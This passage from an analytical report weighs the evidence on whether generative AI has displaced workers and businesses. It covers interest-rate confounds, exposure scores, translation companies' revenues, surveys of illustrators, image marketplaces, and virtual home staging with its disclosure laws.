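Even where exposed occupations did worse, AI may not be the reason. The most serious alternative explanation is interest rates, which the US Federal Reserve began raising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, tracked unemployment risk through October 2025. Workers in highly exposed occupations are normally 20% to 80% less likely to claim unemployment benefits than workers in the least exposed ones. That gap began to narrow in early 2022 and had vanished in some quarters of 2023 to 2025.

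The narrowing closely followed the Federal Reserve's policy rate. When the model let the effect of interest rates vary with exposure, the period after ChatGPT's launch had almost no additional effect. When the model left out interest rates, it showed a large effect after the launch. This difference is a good reason to distrust any study that only compares exposed jobs before and after November 2022. It does not rule out a later effect of AI, because interest rates and AI use rose over much of the same period and a statistical model cannot cleanly separate their effects.

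Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested interest rates but reached a different conclusion. Adjusting for how strongly each occupation had responded to past rate changes left the 18-point gap among young workers unchanged, and the gap kept widening after rates had peaked. They acknowledge that this adjustment may understate the effect of rates on office jobs, because it relies on rate changes before 2020, which acted mostly through industries that make goods.

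The two studies also count different people. Someone who loses a job can claim unemployment benefits, but a new graduate who never found one usually cannot, so a drop in hiring would appear in the payroll data but barely affect the claims. Frank and colleagues tried to fill this gap with 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. They found that graduates from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes had, a change that again began before ChatGPT.

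Over-hiring during the pandemic could explain part of that early decline. In the payroll data, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell about 30 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute 13 of those 30 points to the end of the pandemic boom, which was over by November 2022. The other 17 came later and took young workers' relative employment in exposed jobs below its pre-pandemic level, so a return to normal cannot explain them.

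Levanon's clerical figures are more open to this objection. He compares 2015–19 with 2023–25 and drops the pandemic years, so a correction after over-hiring would fall in his second period. A reader commenting on his post made this point and added that adjusting for industry does not help. If companies in every industry hired too many administrators in 2021, the later cuts would look like a decline in the occupation itself.

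Offshoring also reduces US employment in an occupation without any change in technology, and Levanon accepts that his method cannot separate the effects of offshoring from those of technology. Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer some evidence that offshoring does not fully explain the pattern among young workers. They found the same pattern in occupations that people cannot do remotely, such as bank tellers and receptionists, which are presumably harder to move abroad.

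Job titles also make changes in occupations harder to measure. Over many years employers have relabelled "programmers" as "developers", so some of the decline in programmers shows up as growth in developers. Levanon gives this as a reason not to attribute the whole fall in programming jobs to AI. In the payroll data, job titles are missing for about 30% of the sample, and the researchers filled in many occupations from the same worker's other records.

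The federal survey Levanon used leaves out freelancers, who matter more in trades such as translation and illustration. If a staff designer goes independent and keeps working, the survey records a lost job. Levanon therefore treats his figures for designers and translators as upper limits on the decline. The survey can also understate the decline, because it misses freelancers who lose all their clients. In a trade with many self-employed people, it could miss most of the decline.

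Several of the clearest declines began before generative AI, and Levanon favors the view that AI has sped up changes already under way. That seems reasonable for clerical work. AI probably contributed to the decline among young workers, but no one has yet shown how much of the 19% it caused.

### Were the scores ever forecasts?

Defenders of exposure scores can reply that these tests miss the point because the scores were not meant to forecast job loss. Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to forecast future changes in the occupational composition of employment". Almost every study that Frank, Ahn and Moro reviewed included a similar warning that the link between its scores and job loss was uncertain. Lund and colleagues call the Eloundou scores signals rather than forecasts, and Broady and colleagues treat scores as signs that an occupation will be reorganised.

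Frey and Osborne's 47% figure estimates the share of jobs that computers might be able to do, not expected layoffs. This distinction answers the crudest criticism, ITIF's complaint that 47% of jobs had not disappeared after nine years. Frey and Osborne also had in mind a period of "perhaps a decade or two", which runs to 2033.

The objection that the scores measure only technical potential works less well against Coelli and Borland. They did not expect the probabilities to match actual changes in employment, which depend on many things besides technology. They asked only whether high-risk occupations fared worse than low-risk ones, and whether the probabilities added anything to the older division between routine and non-routine work. If a measure of technical potential cannot help rank occupations after five years, it is of little use for identifying which ones are in danger soon.

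A deeper reason for the weak results supports the defenders. A score does not separate AI that helps workers from AI that replaces them, so its correlation with employment can be close to zero even when AI is changing many occupations a great deal. Levanon makes this argument against studies that find no link between exposure and employment and conclude that AI has had no effect. Those studies may only have shown that the score mixes occupations that gain from AI with occupations that lose.

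The payroll evidence fits this explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues drew on data about how people use Anthropic's Claude and found that employment of young workers fell in occupations where AI mostly did the task for the user, but not consistently where it mostly worked alongside the user. A score that leaves out this difference can still identify where jobs are at risk, as the Eloundou scores did for junior jobs, but it cannot show whether an occupation as a whole will grow or shrink.

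### What the tests say about firms

These studies all count workers by occupation. None measures firms' revenue, prices or customers, so none can show whether a business was displaced.

The payroll data come closest to showing which businesses are displaced, because ADP records which firm employs each worker. However, the firms are anonymous, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues know their industries but could not match them to outside records of AI use. Their main sample includes only firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which leaves out any that closed in between. The results for young workers were similar when Brynjolfsson and colleagues let firms enter and leave the sample, but a firm can leave because it failed or because it changed payroll company. The sample also leans towards large employers and has few firms with fewer than ten staff, while many translators,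 illustrators and home stagers work alone or in very small businesses. The researchers warn that some of the missing young workers may have found jobs at firms outside the sample.

Levanon's adjustment for industry makes sense for his purpose, but if AI takes work away from an entire industry, the adjustment subtracts that loss before he compares occupations. He lists this as one reason his estimates may be too low. The subtracted loss is also the most useful number for judging whether firms in that industry are in trouble.

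Suppose a retailer pays a call-centre company with 20 agents to answer its customers' questions. The retailer cancels the contract, installs a chatbot and hires two agents for the cases the chatbot cannot handle. The call-centre company lays off its 20 agents, so the occupation loses 18 jobs. If the retailer had employed the 20 agents itself and kept two, the occupation would also have lost 18 jobs, but no supplier would have lost a customer.

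## Has AI displaced translators, translation companies, or both?

Machine translation has held back translators' employment in the United States since about 2010, and ChatGPT has since cut the earnings of at least some freelancers. Among translation companies, those that mainly sell translated text have tended to lose revenue or margin, while interpreting companies and most sellers of translation software have held steady or grown.

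### The Google Translate study

Llanos-Paredes and Frey, a co-author of the 47% estimate, studied 695 US local labour markets after 2010, when Google released Translate as a phone app. According to Frey's essay for the Convoco foundation, they measured adoption by each region's interest in Google Translate and compared it with local employment of translators and interpreters. Translator employment did worse where adoption was higher.

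A simple comparison of places could mislead, because a city whose exporters are failing might need fewer translators for reasons unrelated to software. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore used an instrumental variable, an outside factor that changes how much a place uses Google Translate but should affect translator employment in no other way. Their estimate relies only on the part of adoption that follows this factor. They also ran placebo regressions, which repeat the analysis where machine translation should make no difference. An effect there would suggest that something else caused the result. The negative relationship held up under both checks.

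Frey estimates that employers would have added about 28,000 more translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 without widespread machine translation. The figure doesn't count dismissals, and it depends on an estimate of growth that nobody could observe. The effect on pay seems to have been milder. According to Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025), a brief news summary, translators' wages dipped after Google Translate appeared but recovered as translators moved to work the software did badly.

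In *Is Google Translate Replacing Translators*, the translation software company wxrks argues that searches for Google Translate are a poor guide to the trade, because ordinary people use the free tool to read web pages, while large companies buy most translation through vendors and long-term contracts. This is a fair criticism of the measure, but a noisy measure of adoption usually makes an effect look smaller, and would not by itself produce a finding of fewer translator jobs in places with more searches. wxrks also objects that agencies rarely advertise jobs, which matters less because the 28,000 figure comes from employment data. Frey and Llanos-Paredes used job advertisements for a separate result, that employers in high-adoption regions asked less often for Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese.

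Job postings seem to miss much of what happens to translators. Lightcast's *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023) describes an OECD study that found no fall in postings for language professionals. But freelancers do a large part of the work, and agencies don't post a job when they send a freelancer a file.

### What happened to freelancers

Online marketplaces record individual orders, so they show changes that employment surveys miss. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes research that used the fact that Google Translate added languages at different times. The researchers compared language pairs before and after they were added and found 13–20% fewer transactions for regular translation work.

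*AI and Jobs* (2023) applied a similar method to ChatGPT, comparing translators on an online marketplace with construction designers on the same platform, whose work a chatbot could hardly do at the time. After ChatGPT launched, translators' earnings from translation fell by 29.7% relative to the designers. Translation's share of the jobs these translators accepted also fell by 5.7 percentage points, which suggests that some of them replaced part of the lost work with other kinds, so their total income may have fallen by less than 29.7%. The study covers only ChatGPT's first months and a platform for fairly small orders.

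Many freelancers are one-person firms, so their losses count as both occupational and business displacement. They are also the first suppliers that agencies press for lower rates. Nimdzi (2026), a consultancy that ranks the 100 largest language companies each year, found that about a quarter of the companies it surveyed planned to ask their vendors for lower rates.

### Post-editing and the price of a word

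In machine-translation post-editing, software drafts the full translation and a linguist corrects it, sometimes revising every sentence and sometimes only the parts that are wrong. The customer still gets a text that a person has checked, but the agency pays for less of that person's work. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that this arrangement treats the machine's version as nearly complete and reduces the translator's role to "fixing" it. The paper cites a comparison with Taylorism, the early factory system that broke skilled work into small, timed steps.

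*Translators are losing jobs to AI that produces "consistently mediocre results"* (Boing Boing, 2026) gives typical US rates of $0.05–0.15 a word for post-editing and $0.15–0.30 for human translation. It describes this as a fall to 50–70% of the old rate, but its ranges put post-editing at a third to a half of the human translation rate. At half the rate, a translator must correct two words for every word they used to translate to earn the same. That may be possible with a good draft. Nimdzi reports that AI has tripled the output of in-house teams at many agencies, but also that order volumes fell further in 2025 than in 2024, so many post-editors will struggle to find enough extra work.

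*Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) attributes translators' problems more to how companies build machine translation into the work than to the technology itself. It describes platforms that impose poorly paid post-editing on translators and a threat to the lower end of the market, while technology jobs in the industry stay healthy. Nimdzi similarly finds that specialists who audit AI output or adapt texts to another culture can charge more, while people who only post-edit face falling prices. Experienced linguists are leaving because the work is dull, and AI now does the simple jobs that beginners used to learn on.

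Employment at the agencies has fallen more slowly than these complaints might suggest. Nimdzi estimates that overall staffing dropped by less than 5% in 2025, although some companies cut in-house linguists and project managers by 20% to 25%. Yet 27.6% of companies reported a shortage of linguists. Job cuts and a shortage can occur together if good translators quit because of the pay and the post-editing. Employers would record those departures as resignations, even though the cause was a change in how translations are produced.

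Agencies also want to stop charging by the word, since a low word price doesn't cover an expert's time. Nimdzi found that hourly rates were the most common new pricing model companies introduced in 2025 (56.5%), followed by fixed project prices (50%). Customers' purchasing departments often resist this change because per-word prices make suppliers easy to compare.

### A shrinking market and a growing index

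Slator, a news and research company for the language industry, divides suppliers into service companies, which it calls language solutions integrators, and language technology platforms. Service companies take responsibility for delivering a translation, whether or not people work on it, while platforms sell software. In *Inside the USD 30 Billion Language Solutions and AI Market*, a podcast about its latest market report, Slator puts the 2025 market at $30.85 billion, down 2.7% from 2024. Service companies' revenue fell 5.1%, while technology platforms' revenue rose nearly 20%.

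If the two groups make up the whole market, these growth rates mean that service companies had about 90% of it the year before. They then lost roughly $1.5 billion, while the platforms gained roughly $0.6 billion. So about 60% of the money the service companies lost left the measured market, because customers paid lower prices, used free tools or bought less translation, though the data can't separate these causes. The market had already shrunk by 3.07% in 2023, on an older and narrower definition, according to Slator's *How Big Is the Translation Industry*.

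Slator's index of individual companies shows much better results. LocReport's *The 2026 Slator Index* reports that participating service companies grew by 8.2% to a combined $10.3 billion, although 22.9% of them shrank.

| Measure for 2025 | Size | Change on 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Slator, whole market | $30.85bn | −2.7% |
| Slator, service companies | about $27bn (calculated) | −5.1% |
| Slator, technology platforms | about $3.6bn (calculated) | nearly +20% |
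| Slator Index participants | $10.3bn | +8.2% |
| Nimdzi, whole market | $72.6bn | +1.2% |
| Nimdzi, 100 largest companies | $14.3bn | +0.2% to +1.3% |

Acquisitions explain much of the gap between −5.1% and +8.2%. More than half of the growth went to the largest agencies, according to LocReport. CETRA, an agency in the index, reports that most growth was in large companies that had bought others. When a participant buys a firm outside the index, the participant's revenue jumps but customers spend no more. This affects Nimdzi's ranking less, because many of the firms that large companies bought in 2025 were already on its list. Propio bought CyraCom, an interpreting company that ranked 19th, and TransPerfect bought Unbabel and Apostroph. The combined revenue of Nimdzi's 100 companies grew by only about 1%.

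The choice of participants probably matters too, because companies with falling sales have less reason to publish them. Nimdzi suspects the same bias in its own survey. If all the index participants' revenue belonged to Slator's service market, the firms outside the index would have shrunk by about 12%. The real fall was probably smaller, because some of their revenue moved to the buyers and large participants also earn money from work other than translation. Even so, the typical small agency clearly did much worse than the index suggests.

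Nimdzi's market figure, more than twice Slator's, counts some revenue twice, once at the agency and again at the agency's suppliers, and includes translation by customers' own staff. Nimdzi advises suppliers to treat only 60% of it as available to them. A weak dollar also inflated the 2025 dollar revenue of companies that report in other currencies, so the 1.2% growth may be due entirely to exchange rates.

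### TransPerfect and RWS

TransPerfect, the largest company in Nimdzi's ranking, reported revenue of $1.32 billion for 2025, up 7%. Slator's *TransPerfect 2025 Financial Results* notes that traditional language services brought in less than half of it for the first time. The other units include media production, legal support, clinical trial services and contact centres. Language services had made up at least half of revenue in 2024, so they must have grown more slowly than the company as a whole, and they may have shrunk. Some of the 7% growth came from the ten acquisitions the company completed during the year (TransPerfect, 2026). Licensing revenue from GlobalLink, its translation software, rose by 18%.

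RWS, a listed British company, reported in its *Results for the year ended 30 September 2025* (2025) that revenue fell by 4% to £690.1 million, or by 0.7% excluding currency movements and acquisitions. Adjusted profit before tax fell by 43%. Gross margin fell from 46.9% to 43.4%, which RWS attributed mainly to a change in what it sold. It also wrote off £88 million of goodwill, the amount it had paid for past acquisitions beyond the value of their assets, because it no longer expected those businesses to earn enough to justify the price.

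RWS then regrouped its business into Generate, Transform and Protect. Generate prepares data for training AI systems and manages documents, Transform does translation and localisation (adapting products and content to other markets), and Protect handles patents and other intellectual property. The revenue figures in the table come from RWS's *Half Year Report for the Six Months ended 31 March 2026* (2026).

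| Segment | Half-year to March 2025 | Half-year to March 2026 | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate | £68.7m | £99.4m | +44.7% |
| Transform | £226.4m | £210.1m | −7.2% |
| Protect | £49.2m | £50.7m | +3.0% |
| Whole group | £344.3m | £360.3m | +5% |

Without the extra £30.7 million from Generate, RWS's revenue would have fallen by about £15 million. Most of the extra revenue came from AI training data, including a large programme for one existing client, so it may not last. But Slator's *Data-for-Ai as a Growth Opportunity for Language Solutions Integrators* puts the market for such data at about $9.3 billion in 2026, growing by 18% a year. RWS is earning more from training data while its translation segment loses sales.

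Transform's adjusted operating profit still rose, from £8.7 million to £10.2 million, because RWS cut delivery costs and overheads. Its staff fell from 7,990 to 7,499 over the year. RWS attributed the segment's drop in revenue to its deliberate shift towards technology. One half-year isn't enough to show whether the lower revenue or the higher profit will last. RWS's shares fell by 15% on the day of the results, as reported in AJ Bell's *RWS half-year loss narrows but cuts payout and sees forex profit dent*.

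### Which companies lost and which held

Nimdzi found that mid-sized agencies, those ranked 51st to 100th, shrank by 4.3% in 2025, while the ten largest companies grew by 3.6%. It was the first fall for any size group since Nimdzi began reporting these figures in 2021. According to Nimdzi, many of the mid-sized firms depended on government contracts, and budget freezes in the United States and Canada cost some of them up to a quarter of their revenue. They also lacked the money to build their own technology. AI is not the main reason Nimdzi gives for the fall.

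AI is a more convincing cause of the pressure on prices. Some customers expected it to cut their bills by as much as 75%, and others tried to use raw machine output for texts they had previously thought unsuitable for it. Companies that supply other agencies are in a weak position when this happens, because each agency up the chain tries to protect its own margin. In Nimdzi's survey, linguist staffing had the weakest demand of any service, and other language companies ranked near the bottom of the customer groups.

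Interpreting held up best. It brought in 33.6% of the top 100's revenue, with gross margins of about 32%. Equiti, a medical interpreting company, grew by 17.6% without acquisitions, and LanguageLine, the largest interpreting company, held steady at $1.1 billion. Propio grew by 70.6%, but much of that came from buying CyraCom. Interpreters mostly work in hospitals, courts and public offices, where a mistake can do serious harm. They lost some work in 2025 because some immigrants in the United States avoided hospitals and schools for fear of arrest.

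Serving regulated customers protected translation companies less reliably. Nimdzi describes a "flight to safety" towards life sciences, finance and law, where rules still require human checks. Yet RWS's Regulated Industries division shrank by 10% in the year to September 2025, after adjusting for currency and acquisitions, mainly because it did less linguistic validation, which tests translated questionnaires for clinical trials. TransPerfect's co-chief executive, Phil Shawe, told Slator that automated translation now serves most legal uses, with human review in some of them. Regulation seems to keep these customers paying a specialist company, but that company may need fewer translators.

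Some translation technology companies have done well and others badly. Smartling, a translation platform, grew by 93.4% to $96.7 million. Unbabel had raised more than $100 million to do AI translation, but TransPerfect bought it for roughly its liquidation value, according to Nimdzi. Slator's podcast suggests that the surviving companies risk competition from OpenAI, which launched real-time speech translation soon after DeepL, a German translation software company, announced that it would focus more on voice.

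General-purpose products now include much of what agencies used to sell. Chrome translates web pages for free, and YouTube carries a growing amount of AI dubbing. Nimdzi lists Uber, Shopify and Canva among the companies that offer their own language technology or services. Slator's *2025 Language Industry Market Report* (2025) calls this "Translation as a Feature". Slator's market total counts only what buyers spend, so free translations add nothing to it. Some buyers still have reasons to pay. Shawe says recent court decisions have held that a client can lose the right to keep documents confidential in court if they are put through public tools such as ChatGPT or Google Translate. His company sells a secure alternative, so he has a commercial interest in this claim.

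### How the scores compare

Eloundou and colleagues' human raters gave interpreters and translators the highest share of directly exposed tasks of any occupation, and the evidence on workers broadly supports that rating. But by 2023, machine translation had been holding back translator jobs for more than a decade, so the raters were partly recognising something that had already happened.

Frey and Osborne's score of 0.38 looks too low as a guide to translators' prospects. It is easier to defend as an answer to the question they asked, which was whether machines could do every task in the occupation, because customers still pay for human checking and for interpreters. The occupation ranked 78th in the language version of Felten's exposure scores, which is closer to what happened.

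O*NET combines interpreters and translators, so a hospital interpreter and a freelancer who translates product descriptions get the same number in all three scores, even though demand for hospital interpreters has held up and prices for translating product descriptions have fallen. A score based on RWS's payroll would leave out most of the people whose work the company sells, because RWS had 7,649 employees in September 2025 and a network of more than 43,000 outside experts. A payroll-based score also would not distinguish Smartling, whose revenue nearly doubled, from an agency that lost its customers to software.

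## Has AI displaced illustrators and home stagers?

Some illustrators have lost work and income to image generators, although survey estimates of how many vary widely. In home staging, AI competes most directly with people who add furniture to photographs by hand, and much less with stagers who furnish real rooms.

### Early evidence from freelance marketplaces

In 2022 several companies released programs that generate pictures from written descriptions, including DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) studied how these tools affected freelancers on Upwork, a large marketplace for short, mostly remote projects. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among freelancers whose work the tools affected less from the change among those who sold design, images and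 art. This keeps a slump across the whole site from being counted as an effect of the tools. If designers' earnings fell by 8% and other freelancers' earnings fell by 3%, the estimated effect of the tools would be a fall of 5 percentage points.

Designers and artists found less work and earned less after AI image generators came out. High-quality freelancers also did worse, although *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* notes that some of those estimates were not statistically significant.

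*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024) measured client demand by counting job posts and found a 17% fall in posts for image work. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the study used 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023 and found that posts for writing fell by 30% after ChatGPT's launch. The published version also shows that the fall in posts increased competition for each one.

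*"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) grouped jobs on an online marketplace by the skills they required and estimated a near-zero change in the number of image-related jobs after text-to-image tools arrived. The paper suggests that the tools of the time may not have been powerful or general enough to affect a wide range of jobs. The conflict with the 17% figure may also come from differences in how each team defined image work.

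All of this evidence is early. Demirci and colleagues' data ended 20 months before March 2025, when OpenAI added an image generator to GPT-4o, a model that people already used through ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported a million new users in one hour.

### Employment figures and newer surveys

Levanon estimates that employment in American art and design occupations also went from growing by 2.8% a year in 2015–19 to shrinking by 2.7% a year in 2023–25, after adjusting for the industries that employ these workers. These occupations include merchandise displayers, whose losses he attributes to store closures, and graphic designers. He considers graphic designers and translators the two clearest cases of generative AI reducing employment, because their tasks match what the models do, the timing fits, and he sees no other shock that would explain the fall.

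These figures come from employers, so they leave out freelance illustrators. Surveys of artists include freelancers but differ in whom they ask and how. The European Writers' Council reports a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* covers a survey by the Freelance League of Japan, and The Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* covers one by the Nikkei newspaper and Japan's Freelance Association. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed artists mostly in North America and Europe. ZURB, a design company, describes another survey of illustrators.

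| Survey | Who answered | Reported effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Society of Authors, 2024 | Illustrators among the respondents | 26% had lost work |
| Freelance League of Japan, 2026 | 24,991 creative workers, 54% of them illustrators | 12% lost income in the past year |
| Nikkei and Freelance Association, 2026 | About 300 visual creators | 22% lost income in the past year |
| Jiang and colleagues, 2025–26 | 378 professional visual artists | 54% said AI had reduced their income |
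| Survey described by ZURB | Illustrators | About 60% said AI had affected their work or income |

The largest survey gives the lowest figure for losses, and far more of its respondents feared AI than lost income. According to Automaton's *89% of Japanese artists consider generative AI "a serious threat"*, 88.6% of respondents called generative AI a serious threat to their livelihood, while 2.7% lost more than half their income.

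The 54% figure is probably too high for the profession as a whole. Jiang and colleagues found most respondents through social media and told them the survey was about AI's effects on their work. They warn that this attracts people with strong, negative views, and 99% of respondents disliked generative AI. Even in this group, 43% said generative AI had made no difference to their income.

Illustrators who lose commissions to AI also do not necessarily lose income overall. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports a survey of British photographers, a neighbouring trade, in which 58% had lost work to AI but respondents reported a 10% rise in income over the year. Only about a fifth of the Association of Photographers' members replied, so neither number is precise, but together they show why a count of lost commissions cannot be used to measure lost revenue.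 Factors other than AI can also reduce income. The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025) reports slowing income growth among 1,500 illustrators, and ZURB cautions that a survey cannot separate AI's effect on rates from that of a slow year.

### Which illustration work is at risk

Work for companies seems more vulnerable than work for publishers. The main reason Japanese creators gave Nikkei for lower income was a drop in corporate orders. One illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that publishing clients strongly enforce rules against AI, while advertising is less strict. Many clients who refuse AI pictures worry about copyright, quality or their reputation. Some illustrators choose clients based on their stance on AI, and one said the spread of AI pictures had brought in more customers.

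Fees can fall and deadlines can shorten even when the client still hires a person. In the Freelance League survey, illustrators and other creative workers described clients who wanted lower fees and faster delivery, often with AI tools. A third of Jiang and colleagues' respondents had seen shorter deadlines, while 65% had seen no change.

Simple design work is also at risk because AI does it quickly. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, 16 of whom said AI was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for human freelancers. Thirteen of those 16 also used AI in their work. One designer said a logo that used to take three to five days now takes at most 15 minutes. Of the 11 design and media freelancers, ten used AI and seven said it was replacing human work.

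The main evidence against displacement comes from how artists use AI and from job postings. The Association for Cultural Economics International describes research in which artists used generative AI mostly to develop ideas, make drafts and automate basic tasks. This fits a change in artists' tasks better than immediate replacement. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) compares two sets of US job postings six months apart and finds an increase in those for creative professionals. However, Adobe sells AI tools to these professionals, and six months is too short to establish a trend. Most freelance illustrators also find work through commissions, which job postings don't include.

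An illustrator who never uses AI can still lose a sale to someone who does, so artists' own use of AI is only part of what determines whether they are displaced.

### Stock images and art platforms

Stock-image companies license ready-made pictures, often supplied by independent artists. *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025) describes research by Samuel Goldberg and H. Tai Lam on a marketplace with nearly 500 million images and videos. In December 2022 the marketplace began to accept AI pictures if sellers labelled them. It excluded AI pictures from categories intended mainly for editorial use, so Goldberg and Lam could compare categories with and without them.

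Where the marketplace allowed AI, the number of new images per month rose by 78%, the number of active sellers by 88%, and total sales by 39%. But purchases of pictures made without AI fell, and the number of artists working without it dropped by 23%. Goldberg and Lam conclude that buyers treat AI pictures as substitutes for human-made ones.

The number of sellers grew faster than sales, so the average seller probably sold less. A marketplace that takes a share of each sale can therefore grow while many of its suppliers lose business. Goldberg suspects that the artists who left were the weaker ones, because the quality of the remaining human pictures improved.

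In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied artists who post their own work on Pixiv, the world's largest site for anime and manga art. NovelAI's image generator, released in October 2022, was very good at this style and cost as little as $10 a month. By November, about 22% of new illustration posts were AI-generated, compared with only 4% of comics. A comic's characters must look the same in every panel, which the generator could not easily manage, so Kim and colleagues used comic artists as the comparison group.

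After the launch, illustrators who did not use AI posted 10.1% fewer works than they would have if their output had followed the same trend as comic artists' output. The fall was 14.3% among those who linked to commercial pages, such as paid subscriptions. Illustrations also attracted fewer bookmarks, which matter because artists on Pixiv turn attention into subscribers and paid requests. Uploads and bookmarks fell most for the franchises with the most AI pictures, such as Pokémon. The most exposed illustrators responded by covering more franchises.

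Uploads are only an indirect sign of income. The estimate may be slightly too small, since comic artists also faced some competition from AI.

The Chinese art platform described earlier did better in the same month. Prices fell, but orders rose sharply and revenue grew 56%. Zhang and colleagues also report that established creators there kept most of the market and gained the most. One plausible reason for the difference is that fewer than 0.5% of Pixiv's established creators took up AI, so nearly all of them faced new competition without lower costs of their own.

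### Three kinds of home staging

A physical stager brings furniture to the house and takes it away after the sale. In human-edited virtual staging, an editor adds furniture to a photograph. AI virtual staging adds it automatically, usually in a style the user picks from a list.

RISMedia, a real estate news company, reports that physical staging costs $300 to $600 for a first consultation and then $500 to $600 per room per month, or about $2,000 to $2,400 a month for a 2,000-square-foot home. It reports that PlanOmatic, a property photography company, charges $99 an image for virtual staging. Staging the house for two months would cost $4,300 to $5,400, while four virtually staged photographs would cost $396.

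The two services overlap mostly online, where buyers usually start looking, so even such a large gap need not end physical staging. About 81% of buyers call listing photos the most important factor in judging a home, according to National Association of Realtors research cited by Florida Realtors (2026). But an edited photo doesn't furnish the empty room that buyers see when they visit. In *AI is becoming more common in real estate photos* (Arsenych, 2026), Ontario broker Marco Pedri says buyers will not act on an attractive listing if the home does not match it.

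In an older edition of the National Association of Realtors' staging profile, from 2024 or before, 77% of buyers' agents said photos mattered more or much more to their clients, compared with 58% for physical staging and 42% for virtual tours. About 23% of sellers' agents staged every home before listing it.

Physical staging can also pay for itself. In the same profile, 20% of buyers' agents said it raised offers by 1% to 5%. On a $400,000 home, that is $4,000 to $20,000, and the low end roughly covers two months of furniture rental. These are agents' opinions, and virtual staging may bring part of the same gain, but the estimates help explain why some sellers still pay for real furniture.

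### Zillow and the staging button

Companies that sell staged images face a more direct threat. In October 2024 Zillow, the US property site, bought Virtual Staging AI, whose software adds furniture to photos of rooms. In September 2025 Zillow put the technology into Showcase, its enhanced listing format, as Inman's *Zillow Ditches Outdated Decor With Showcase Virtual Staging* reports. Zillow also added it to Aryeo, its platform for property photography.

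On a Zillow Showcase listing, a shopper can press a button to clear a room or refurnish it in one of several styles, including Scandinavian, farmhouse and midcentury, and compare the result with the original. An agent who ordered three versions of a living room from an editor at $99 per image would pay $297. Shoppers can now make those versions themselves while they look at the house, so the editor has no order to fill. The agent also has less reason to look for a separate staging product, because Zillow already supplies one that includes this feature.

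Even if shoppers can restyle a room themselves, agents may still want a good staged cover photo to attract them, and photographers and editors could keep that work. The version of the restyling tool in Aryeo, which photographers and agents use to prepare listings, competes more directly for that work.

Listing photos suggest that virtual staging is still fairly uncommon. Coraly, which sells software to estate agents, examined about 40,000 main listing photos from Zillow, Redfin, Realtor.com and Homes.com in the first quarter of 2026 and found signs of digital alteration in nearly 11%, according to Real Estate News' *How should MLSs, portals address AI-enhanced listing photos?* (2026). But 69% of the altered photos had a new sky, so only about 3% of all photos were altered but kept their original sky. Most indoor staging must be in that 3%, along with other edits such as removing objects.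 The real share may be higher, since good edits are hard to detect and the sample covered only the main photos.

### Disclosure rules

Several governments now require agents to tell buyers about edited photos. *California AB 723* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, requires an agent who advertises a home for sale with a digitally altered image to disclose the alteration on or next to the image and link to the original. Adding or removing furniture counts as an alteration, but cropping, sharpening and correcting the colour do not, as long as they do not change how the property is represented.

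The rules elsewhere differ in reach:

- Wisconsin will require disclosure from 1 January 2027, but only where the alteration creates a false or misleading impression of the property, under *Wisconsin § 452.136* (2026).
- Ontario's regulator updated its guidelines in October 2026, and the press reported them in November. Agents must disclose AI staging and check AI content against the physical property.
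- New York City proposed disclosure rules for rental listings in July 2026. Zillow supported clear disclosure and told Fortune (2026) that it already labels its staged images and pairs them with the originals.

Quebec's brokers' association wants defined categories for alterations to home listings, its director of brokerage practice told Beauchemin (2026) in *AI-modified home listings are everywhere*, because removing a bag from a counter is not the same as adding a pool.

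So far, many agents do not disclose altered photos. Delozier (2026) reports in *Most AI-altered listings go undisclosed, California law bans it* that more than 90% of altered photos in Coraly's sample had no visible notice on the image, in the caption or in the listing text. The sample covers the whole country, so the figure does not measure how many Californian agents break the law. Coraly also has an interest in showing that the problem is large, because it helped San Diego's listing service build a tool for complying with the law.

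These rules make virtual staging slightly less convenient and don't affect physical staging, since a photograph of a real sofa is not an altered image. They are unlikely to send many sellers back to rented furniture, because they neither forbid virtual staging nor make it expensive. They may create some work for photographers. Bisnow's *The New Challenge For Apartment Managers* (2026) reports that apartment owners often have no copies of their old photos and may need new shoots to prove that listings are accurate.

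### What the scores would have predicted

Illustrators sell pictures, so a customer who is satisfied with a generated picture no longer needs the illustrator. Physical home stagers sell furnished rooms, which a generated picture can replace only until buyers visit the home. Editors who add furniture to photographs have the same customers as stagers, but they sell pictures, as illustrators do.

Frey and Osborne's scores don't reflect this difference. They gave fine artists, including illustrators, a probability of 0.042 and graphic designers 0.082, which put both among the safest occupations. Illustrators have lost commissions and graphic design employment has fallen, so these are two of the clearest errors in their list. If stagers belong with interior designers, their score of 0.022 looks reasonable for those who move furniture but would be a poor guide for those who edit photos.

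The language version of Felten and colleagues' score also ranked illustrators low, but it doesn't measure exposure to image tools. Their image-generation version is more relevant here, although it would still give illustrators and sculptors the same score.

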